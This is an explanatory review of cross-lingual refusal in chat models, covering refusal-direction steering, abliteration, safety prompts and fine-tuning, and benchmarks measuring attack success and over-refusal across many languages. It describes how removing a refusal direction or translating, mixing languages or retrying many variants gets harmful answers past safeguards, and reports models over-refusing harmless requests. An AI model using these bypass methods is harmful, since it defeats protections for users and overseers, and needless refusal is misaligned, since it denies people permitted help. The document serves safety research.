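# Cross-lingual transfer of refusal under steering, safety prompts and safety fine-tuning

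## Refusal, the three ways of controlling it, and how languages are compared

A large language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further to follow instructions, and in the same stage they train it to refuse, or decline to help with, some requests. Chat models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance when a request lacks information or asks for something the model cannot do. The refusals discussed here are those that developers intend for harmful requests. The assistant should decline to help with a crime but still answer a question that only sounds alarming.

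Refusal transfers unevenly between languages. A model that refuses a harmful request in English sometimes answers the same request when it is translated, most often into a language with little text on the web.

The unevenness starts with the training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests with good replies and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until it imitates those replies. For a harmful request, the good reply is a refusal. A second stage usually trains the model on preferences. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a separate model is trained to predict their judgements, and the chat model is trained to score well with that separate model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that needs neither the separate model nor reinforcement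 learning. It trains the chat model directly on pairs of replies to the same request, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, collected more than 4,000 such pairs in each of 12 European languages, always with a refusal as the preferred reply and a harmful answer as the rejected one.

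Data of this kind is rare outside English. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found 113 (78.5%) exclusively in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and 16 combined English with other languages. The count runs to December 2024, and larger multilingual sets have appeared since, but Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, still describe methods that depend on large annotated datasets which most languages do not have. Such data is scarce partly because native speakers who will write or check harmful prompts are expensive to recruit, and machine translation leaves in the people and places from the English original. Well-aligned models also often refuse to translate harmful prompts, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) describe in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

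### The refusal direction

A chat model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens (attention), then processes each token separately in a small network, adding the result to the list both times. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can average activations and measure the distances between them.

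Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this to find where refusal comes from. They gave each chat model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the few formatting tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request and has written nothing yet. They then took the difference of the two averages:

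r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Every layer and every one of those token positions yields a candidate r. The researchers kept the one that worked best on a further 32 instructions of each sort. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector r̂, the refusal direction. How far a request's activation x lies along it is a projection, a single number:

s(x) = x · r̂

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call s(x) the harmfulness score, and they call the direction itself the harmfulness direction, although they build it the same way. With r̂ in hand there are two things to do to a running model. One can add a multiple of the direction, or remove whatever part of the activation lies along it:

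adding: x′ = x + α r̂

removing: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose harmful requests have an average activation of (5, 4) and harmless ones (2, 0). The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation (4, 3) has a harmfulness score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, between the harmless average of 1.2 and the harmful average of 6.2. Adding the direction with α = 5 moves the activation to (7, 7) and raises its score to 9.8. Removing the direction from the original activation moves it to (1.12, −0.84), where the score is zero. Neither change affects the part of the activation perpendicular to r̂.

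Arditi and colleagues add the direction at only one layer but remove it at every layer, so that no later layer can write it back. Replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W makes the removal permanent. Researchers often use the resulting "abliterated" model as a stand-in for a model without safety training.

Values of the steering strength α are not directly comparable across models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed α = 100 on Google's Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 on Meta's Llama-3-8B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*.

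Arditi and colleagues showed that, for English instructions, this one direction was enough to switch refusal off or on in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, replying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later extended the test to 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*.

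The single direction has since turned out to be a simplification. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several independent ones, as well as cones of directions in which any positive mixture also controls refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests with missing information. The typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused. One direction therefore works well enough for someone who only wants more or fewer refusals, even though it describes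 the mechanism poorly.

One complication matters more for other languages. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness, read at the end of the instruction, from a direction for refusal, read just after it. A model can then register a request as harmful and still answer it. (Zhao and colleagues use "harmfulness direction" for something distinct from refusal, which Aziz and colleagues do not.)

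### Steering, fine-tuning and prompts

Activation steering applies the additions and removals described above while the model runs. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the steering stops. It requires access to the activations, which developers and anyone running an open model on their own machines have, but customers of a closed commercial service do not. Plain addition also pushes the model towards refusing every request, whatever its content. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by running a classifier on the activations and adding the direction only for requests classified as harmful. The version by Aziz and colleagues also removes the direction for requests classified as harmless.

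Safety fine-tuning changes the model's weights through SFT, DPO or both in sequence. It requires access to the weights, suitable data and computing power for training, but the trained model needs nothing extra at inference. The effect is permanent and hard to limit to the intended behaviour, so developers check afterwards whether the model has lost general ability.

A safety prompt is an instruction that tells the model to avoid harmful answers, usually placed in the system prompt that precedes the conversation. Anyone who can write to the model can use one. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested the official safety prompt of Meta's Llama-2 on eight small chat models. On one Mistral model it cut compliance with harmful queries from 27% to 0%, while refusals of harmless queries rose from 0% to 2%. Llama-2 itself complied with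 none of the harmful queries even without the prompt, so the prompt only raised its refusals of harmless queries, from 4% to 21%. In the models' activations, the researchers found that safety prompts moved both harmful and harmless queries in a direction that makes refusal more likely, much as a crude form of steering would, but hardly improved the separation between the two groups.

### Comparing languages

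Developers rarely publish what share of a model's training text is in which language, so researchers fall back on the web. Aziz and colleagues use the share of each language in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages:

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in the study by Aziz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
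| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

Studies apply the resource labels differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who compare only European languages, group Polish with Latvian and Slovenian as low-resource. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern Polish in one study and Yoruba in another, two very different cases. A language's tier also does not show how a particular model behaves in it. Wang and colleagues describe that behavior with the term "safety-aligned language", which means a language in which the model being studied already refuses harmful requests reliably.

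To compare languages, researchers usually translate one set of English requests. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to build PolyRefuse, a dataset with 572 harmful test requests per language. This gives every language the same requests, but some translations are bad, and all of them keep the English setting. Localized prompts instead rebuild each request around the people, places and idioms of a culture. Neuwinger and colleagues do this semi-mechanically by cutting the harmful phrases out of a request, translating the remaining frame, and filling the gaps with local names. Filling the same gaps with innocent phrases gives a matching harmless version of each request.

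Studies also need a way to judge the replies. Early English studies searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which doesn't work for Thai. Wang and colleagues translate replies back into English and pass them to a classifier. Aziz and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini to label the replies, and a human check of 600 labels agreed with it 92.5% of the time. An overall figure like this can hide lower accuracy on some kinds of text. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, checked their automatic judge against human annotators and measured 88.7% accuracy overall but only 77.5% on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Some of the measured difference between two languages may therefore come from the judge's errors.

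The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues call it the compliance rate. Some developers instead report refusal accuracy, which *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, defines as 1 minus ASR. This conversion is valid only if every reply that fails to refuse is harmful, which was not the case in an audit by Zbib and colleagues. They found 44 replies to harmful Arabic prompts that did not effectively refuse. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user somewhere safe. I expect the confused share to grow in languages that a model handles badly.

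The confused share may well be larger in languages that a model handles badly.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Without it, the refusal rate on harmful requests can be misleading. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic without steering. An existing steering method called AdaSteer raised this to 71.9%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.4% to 81.6%. The steered model refused most requests, including a larger share of the harmless ones than of the harmful ones.

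Refusal selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. For AdaSteer in this example it is 71.9 − 81.6 = −9.7 points. The conditional steering of Aziz and colleagues refused only 32.2% of the harmful requests but also only 10.4% of the harmless ones, so its selectivity is 21.8 points. An assistant that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones has the same selectivity as one that refuses 55% and 5%, even though they behave very differently, so it is best to see both rates.

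The problem also occurs without steering and in languages other than Amharic. When Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five models on refusals alone, all five refused more than 80% of harmless Arabic prompts within 30 training steps. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an ASR of 0.5% or less on Neuwinger and colleagues' translated requests, but it refused 32% of the harmless counterparts in one test set and 45% in the other. These two refusal rates are probably somewhat too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

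Over-refusal rates don't capture all the helpfulness lost to safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, gave harmless but alarming-sounding questions to safety-trained models and to abliterated copies of them, and had another model pick the more helpful reply. On two of the three question sets, the safety-trained models and their copies refused almost equally often in most settings. The judge still often preferred the abliterated copy, mainly because its answers were more complete and easier to act on. The safety-trained models' disadvantage was generally larger outside English.

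The last measure, language consistency, is the share of replies written in the language of the request. ASR doesn't measure this, so an English refusal of a harmful request in Latvian counts as a success for safety even if the user can't read English.

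## How much less often models refuse in other languages

In 2023 Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. Most got past its refusals in low-resource languages and fewer than 15% did in high-resource ones, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. In 2024 Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They considered both attackers who choose a language to get past refusals and people who do so unintentionally by writing in their own language. Shen and colleagues found in the same year that models also follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. This complicates the measurements, because a model that does not refuse a harmful request may still be unable to follow it.

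Another kind of attack mixes several languages in one request. Lemofouet and colleagues cite success rates of up to 67% on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4. Many people, for example in much of Africa, also mix languages in ordinary speech, so weak refusal on mixed text affects people who intend no attack.

All of these results come from models that newer ones have long since replaced. Among current models, the gap in refusal rates between English and other languages ranges from almost nothing to very large, and at least one model refuses more often on average in other languages than in English.

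### Eight open models in 60 languages

In October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues published MSafeTemp, a set of requests built from translated templates. Its main test starts from 200 requests in HarmBench, a public set for testing whether models refuse. For each request in each language, the researchers produced a translated template and two paraphrases, then filled each of the three with up to five sets of harmful phrases, giving up to 15 variants. They gave each model about 213,000 prompts, including harmless counterparts, and used a separate model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, to judge the replies.

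The table gives the ASR on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on the harmless ones, in percent:

| Model | English original | English template | Translated | Localized | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
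| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

The English originals are the 200 unmodified requests. The English templates went through the same steps as the other-language versions except translation, so they are the fairer baseline.

Translation weakened refusal most in Olmo-3.1-32B. The model gave no harmful answers to the original prompts and very few to the English templates, so the rise to 13.7% after translation comes from the change of language and not from the rewriting. The rate was 2.4% in French and 2.5% in Spanish, but 24.4% in Greek and 25.8% in Albanian.

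Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B had almost no gap, with rates of only 1.2% and 3.1% even in Zulu. GPT-OSS-20B's low rates come with the heavy over-refusal already described, which has little to do with translation because the model also refused 36.3% of the harmless requests in English. It also belongs to the same model family as the judge, which may have made its scores look better. Qwen refused far fewer harmless requests, though its over-refusal rose to 17.0% in a further test built from 500 requests, nearly all with adversarial wording.

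Llama-3.3-70B had the highest ASR in English and a lower average ASR in translation. Part of that improvement comes from the templates, since the rate had already dropped from 13.0% to 8.0% before any translation. Llama's ASR also varied widely by language. It was 16.0% in Yoruba and 14.5% in Japanese, both higher than in English, and 0.4% in Dutch. However, Llama also refused 27.8% of the harmless requests in Dutch, compared with 0.7% in English. In the test with adversarial wording, it refused 50.2% of the harmless requests in Dutch and 1.3% in English.

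Other models show the same trade in the opposite direction:

| Model | Language | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English (template) | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| | Dutch | 0.4 | 27.8 |
| | Yoruba | 16.0 | 0.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | English (template) | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| | French | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| | Greek | 24.4 | 1.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | English (template) | 0.3 | 33.0 |
| | Yoruba | 15.5 | 3.1 |
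| | Hausa | 11.1 | 0.0 |

In all three models, a change of language that raises one kind of error, complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, tends to lower the other. Apertus-v1.5-8B, from a Swiss family of open models, is the clearest case. Its average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.9% suggests that safety carried over well, but its ASR in Hausa was 11.1%. It refused a third of the harmless requests in English and none in Hausa. The pattern looks more like a change in how readily the models refuse anything than a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although these rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

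The effect of translation also depends on the kind of request. Translation lowered Gemma-4-31B's ASR on plain HarmBench requests but raised it from 0.8% to 3.2% on adversarial ones. For Olmo, Apertus-8B and Apertus-70B, it raised ASR on both. Against these four models, translated adversarial requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Apertus-70B had a larger gap than the newer Apertus-8B, so parameter count doesn't reliably predict the gap.

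The English figures are also less certain than the translated ones, since each is based on at most 200 requests. The 95% interval is 8.5% to 18.0% for Llama's English originals and 4.5% to 6.1% for its translated requests.

An average ASR measures the success of a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. Each HarmBench request has about 870 translated variants across all the languages. For Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B, every request the model had refused in the original English got a harmful answer in at least one variant. The share was 42% for Qwen and 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. These shares are not comparable with the ASRs, because with hundreds of attempts even a tiny error rate in the model or the judge will produce a success somewhere. They do show why testing one wording per language can mislead. For Apertus-70B, 12.3% of the templates produced a harmful answer when tried with one set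 of harmful phrases, and 29.9% did when tried with all the sets.

### Tests by governments and developers

Government bodies have also measured the gap. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Native speakers validated the translations, and human annotators marked the replies instead of an automatic judge.

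The institutes' main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of replies that are both safe and relevant to the request. Results in the other nine languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of English. The rate was above 80% for one model and above 60% for the other, but the institutes do not say which model was which. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as did Swahili. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property.

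These results are milder than some of the early figures, but they are weaker evidence than the number of institutes suggests. Each language had a single scored run, most had few annotators, and Google has since moved on from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4. The acceptability rate also differs from the ASR in how it treats garbled replies to harmful requests. Such a reply lowers the acceptability rate because it fails the relevance test, but it counts as safe in the ASR because it does no harm.

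The annotators also noticed that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning but then gave some of the harmful instructions, which a yes-or-no label would not show.

Anthropic (2026) tested refusal by Claude Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests overall and refused 0.06% of benign ones, with minimal differences between languages. None of the seven is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure, so the result does not cover the languages in which open models do worst.

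Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the newer model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also notes that output quality varies by language, and it measures multilingual performance with two exam-style benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic compared the accuracy of answers in English and several low-resource languages. These accuracy tests show whether a model can work in a language, but not whether it refuses.

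### What local harms add

A model could refuse every translated harmful request and still comply with one about a local extremist group or an ethnic insult that few English texts mention. Neuwinger and colleagues tested this with localized requests. For most models, the ASR was lower on these than on the translated requests. For Apertus-70B, for example, it was 6.0% rather than 13.0%. For Apertus-8B it was higher, at 12.2% compared with 10.1%.

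The two averages cover different mixtures of requests, because local names fitted only 27% of the HarmBench templates. The researchers therefore compared Apertus-8B and Olmo on matched requests in the same twelve languages. With generic phrases, the ASR was 11.2% for Apertus-8B and 14.0% for Olmo. With local names and otherwise identical wording, it was 13.1% and 13.3%. Local names made hardly any difference to how often these models failed.

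The local names did change which requests succeeded. Fewer than half of the requests that broke a model in either version broke it in both. Of the failures that appeared in only one version, about 45% appeared in the version with local names. Testing only the translated requests would have given a good estimate of the failure rate but missed many of the failures.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the English originals. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and uses ten categories of harm drawn up with advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa. The language model Grok 3 wrote scenarios for each country on topics such as ethnic tensions and access to healthcare, and three native speakers judged whether each was plausible and true to the culture. Each scenario yielded two harmful and two harmless requests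 in English, and annotators corrected machine translations of them into the African language. The benchmark has about 1,000 test requests per language, while earlier African benchmarks typically had a few hundred. IndoSafety (Azmi and colleagues, 2025) is a comparable set for the languages of Indonesia.

Since the English and African versions describe the same local situation, the comparison isolates the effect of language. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored replies from 0 to 100 on how they handled safety and on the quality of the language. These are scores and not refusal rates, and they are available for a small selection of models:

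| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best commercial model has almost no safety gap, even on African scenarios, although it comes from the same family as the judge. The small open models have very large gaps and lose the most in language quality. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 66.9 on African scenarios written in English, so language does not fully explain its trouble with them.

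Some local harms come from a model's lack of local knowledge rather than a failure to refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS-20B, writing in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Asking about such a product is harmless, so refusing would not be the right answer. The same model had an attack success rate of 0.5% on MSafeTemp's translated Hausa requests, which does not reflect this problem.

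### What distorts the figures

Most of these comparisons assume that the translated request keeps the original meaning and reads naturally. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work showing that requests combining several harms often change meaning in translation. Vij and colleagues point out that leftover English names turn a translated prompt into mixed-language text, which makes it a worse test. A poor translation can raise the ASR by blurring the harmful part so that the model no longer refuses, or lower it by garbling the request so that the model can't give a useful answer.

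Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to rate some of their prompts in ten European languages and Chinese. The average naturalness score was 4.43 out of 5, but Greek scored only 3.38 and French 3.64, each from a single rater. No speaker of Yoruba, Hausa or Bengali took part, although several models did badly in those languages. Only other language models checked the quality of the prompts in those three languages.

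The judge is another source of error. Neuwinger and colleagues had models from a different family re-judge 5,000 replies. Agreement on over-refusal was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On harmful answers, kappa was only 0.40 and 0.46 for the two alternative judges, mostly because the original judge was stricter and counted partly compliant answers as harmful. The absolute ASRs therefore depend considerably on the choice of judge. The increase in ASR from translation was more consistent across judges. In the three cases where the original judge found that translation raised the ASR of a model without extra safety training, one alternative judge agreed on all three and the other on two, with the third result too noisy to interpret.

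Judging is harder still when the judge doesn't know the language well or misses its politeness conventions. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided direct rejection in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi because it would seem impolite, so a judge that looks for a blunt "no" will miss some refusals. An existing multilingual refusal detector had an F1 score below 70 on AfriGuard's replies, where 100 means no mistakes, while a detector that Azime and colleagues trained partly on African languages scored above 90. They also found that some candidate judges blocked the harmful material instead of judging it. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used filters for unsafe prompts, tended to label harmful African-language prompts as safe, and a judge with the same bias would make a model look safer than it is.

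Requiring a particular reply format can also make models look safer than they are. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of 12 Indian languages in which prompts that demanded answers in JSON raised the number of refusals without preventing harmful answers.

Some replies neither refuse nor help. Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for broken, incomplete or irrelevant answers that give no harmful help, even though the model has not recognised anything to refuse. Vij and colleagues saw more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in better-resourced languages, and added a "not applicable" label for edge cases. Neuwinger and colleagues ran their HarmBench evaluation before they had a filter for degenerate replies, so such replies count as safe in their ASRs.

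In MSafeTemp, GPT-OSS-20B's ASR was 2.3% in Amharic, 1.5% in Yoruba and 3.1% in Zulu, which would make it one of the safest models available. But in AfriGuard, its safety score was 47.1 over ten African languages, including those three, and its language quality score was 6.4. The results probably differ because many of its replies were too poor to help anyone, which would keep its ASR low even when it didn't refuse. This remains a guess because the tests use different requests and judges, but a model that understood the requests and declined them properly would be unlikely to score so low on language quality.

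The same doubt applies to any low ASR in a language that a model handles badly. Olmo-3.1-32B had an ASR of 7.8% in Amharic, about a third of its ASR in Greek, and it refused only 0.8% of the harmless Amharic requests. It may have refused most harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, or it may have failed to understand many of the harmful ones. Counting the replies that neither refused nor helped would show which, but the ASR doesn't give that count.

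## Evidence for and against a refusal direction shared by all languages

A model that refuses less often in Yoruba than in English could have a single refusal mechanism that Yoruba requests trigger only weakly, or it could have learned refusal separately for each language and learned it badly for Yoruba. Fixing refusal in English can improve it in Yoruba only if the two languages share a mechanism.

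Wang and colleagues argue that languages share a refusal direction, based on evidence from 14 languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured refusal directions in four African languages and found that they had almost nothing in common with the English one. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured these directions.

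### One direction, removed and added in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse by taking the English requests that Arditi and colleagues had used and translating them into 13 languages. To check the translations, they converted them back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original. Dutch scored 91.4 out of 100, and Yoruba scored lowest at 72.4.

Each language gets its own direction, starting with a filter. The researchers drop every harmful request that the model does not seem about to refuse, which they judge from a refusal score at the first token of the reply:

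refusal score = log(P) − log(1 − P)

Here P is the total probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal in that language, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. A score above zero means that P is greater than one half. The procedure of Arditi and colleagues then uses the requests that pass to compute one candidate direction for each layer and formatting token.

To choose among the candidates, the researchers remove each one from the running model and measure how far the refusal score drops. They keep the candidate with the largest drop, provided that removing it barely disturbs the model otherwise. (The limit is a KL divergence of 0.2 between the first-token probabilities before and after, where 0 means no change.)

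The effect of removing a direction depends heavily on which candidate is selected. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected English direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing a different candidate, from layer 12, gave a refusal rate of 100%. The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts is therefore not always a refusal direction, even in a middle layer.

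Before any intervention, the three main models had these ASRs, in percent, on the 572 test requests in each language:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Removing the English refusal direction raised the attack success rate substantially in every safety-aligned language and in every model tested. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of the harmful requests, the rate rose to 87%.

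That result alone would also fit a model that processes every language through English, so the researchers separately removed directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai. With each one removed, the ASR approached or exceeded 90% in the other safety-aligned languages, and Gemma's ASR in Yoruba also exceeded 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly to most languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

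Wang and colleagues use "safety-aligned" loosely. They chose German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned source languages, but Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate in all three is above 10%, the threshold they use to highlight vulnerabilities. The model's refusal directions from these languages still worked, so a model apparently does not need to refuse very reliably in a language for that language to yield a usable direction.

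Adding a direction had the opposite effect. The English direction reduced Gemma's ASR to 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. In Yoruba, again the exception, Gemma's ASR fell only from 58% to 28%, and the other models also kept complying more than they did in other languages.

The researchers also compared harmful requests that the models complied with to those they refused. In six languages, they subtracted the average activation of the refused requests from that of the successful ones. Adding this difference to the activations of refused requests made the models comply with between 20% and 100% of them, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it from the activations of successful requests reduced compliance from 100% to 25% or less. Within a language, successful and refused requests therefore differ along a direction that affects whether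 the model complies, in Russian and Thai as well as in German.

These ASRs count any reply that the WildGuard classifier does not label a refusal, so they can include harmless replies. In one Korean example, Gemma agreed to write a campaign that demeans people but wrote a supportive one instead. Wang and colleagues describe such replies as a small fraction of the total.

### What "approximately parallel" means

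Wang and colleagues explain the transfer geometrically: the refusal directions of different languages are approximately parallel. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. For example, the made-up English difference r = (3, 4) from the first section and a German difference of (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. In a 4,096-dimensional space such as Llama-3.1-8B's, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even a value of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

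The refusal directions of two languages are parallel if the step from the average harmless request to the average harmful request points the same way in both. This can hold even when the languages occupy different regions of activation space, for example with Thai requests in one region and English requests in another.

To test whether refusal directions are parallel across languages, Wang and colleagues compared the direction from each source language, taken at its selected layer and token, with the difference between harmful and harmless requests in every other language at all layers. The similarity was consistently high and peaked near the layer where the source direction came from, which was around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B. Their explanation for why translated harmful requests still get through is that the harmful and harmless groups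 can be close together or overlap even when the directions are parallel.

### A diffusion model trained on English and Chinese

The models in PolyRefuse all write one token after another. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran a similar test on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps. Its training text was mainly English, Chinese and code. The researchers selected a direction in one language and removed it at every layer, token and step while the model answered 100 harmful requests in the other language. The table shows the percentage of replies with a refusal phrase and the percentage that the classifier Llama Guard 2 judged safe:

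| Direction from | Requests in | Refusal phrases, before and after | Judged safe, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Chinese | 97 → 1 | 99 → 31 |
| Chinese | English | 86 → 3 | 100 → 9 |

The list of refusal phrases is in English, so the safety judgements are better evidence for Chinese replies. Safety scores also fall steeply. The searches in the two languages also selected nearby layers and token positions.

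This extends the finding to a different kind of model, but English and Chinese are both among the best-resourced languages, so it isn't evidence about Twi or Hausa. The researchers also applied the direction to Llama-3-8B and saw no effect, which they take as a sign that the representation of safety depends on the architecture. I think this is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Two separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system, even if they have the same architecture, so there is no reason to expect a vector from one to be meaningful in the other.

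### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with very little data, and it was also the exception. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested whether this was peculiar to Yoruba by repeating the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Belarusian is close to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic. The table gives the ASR in percent, first without any intervention and then after removing the direction from each source language:

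| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

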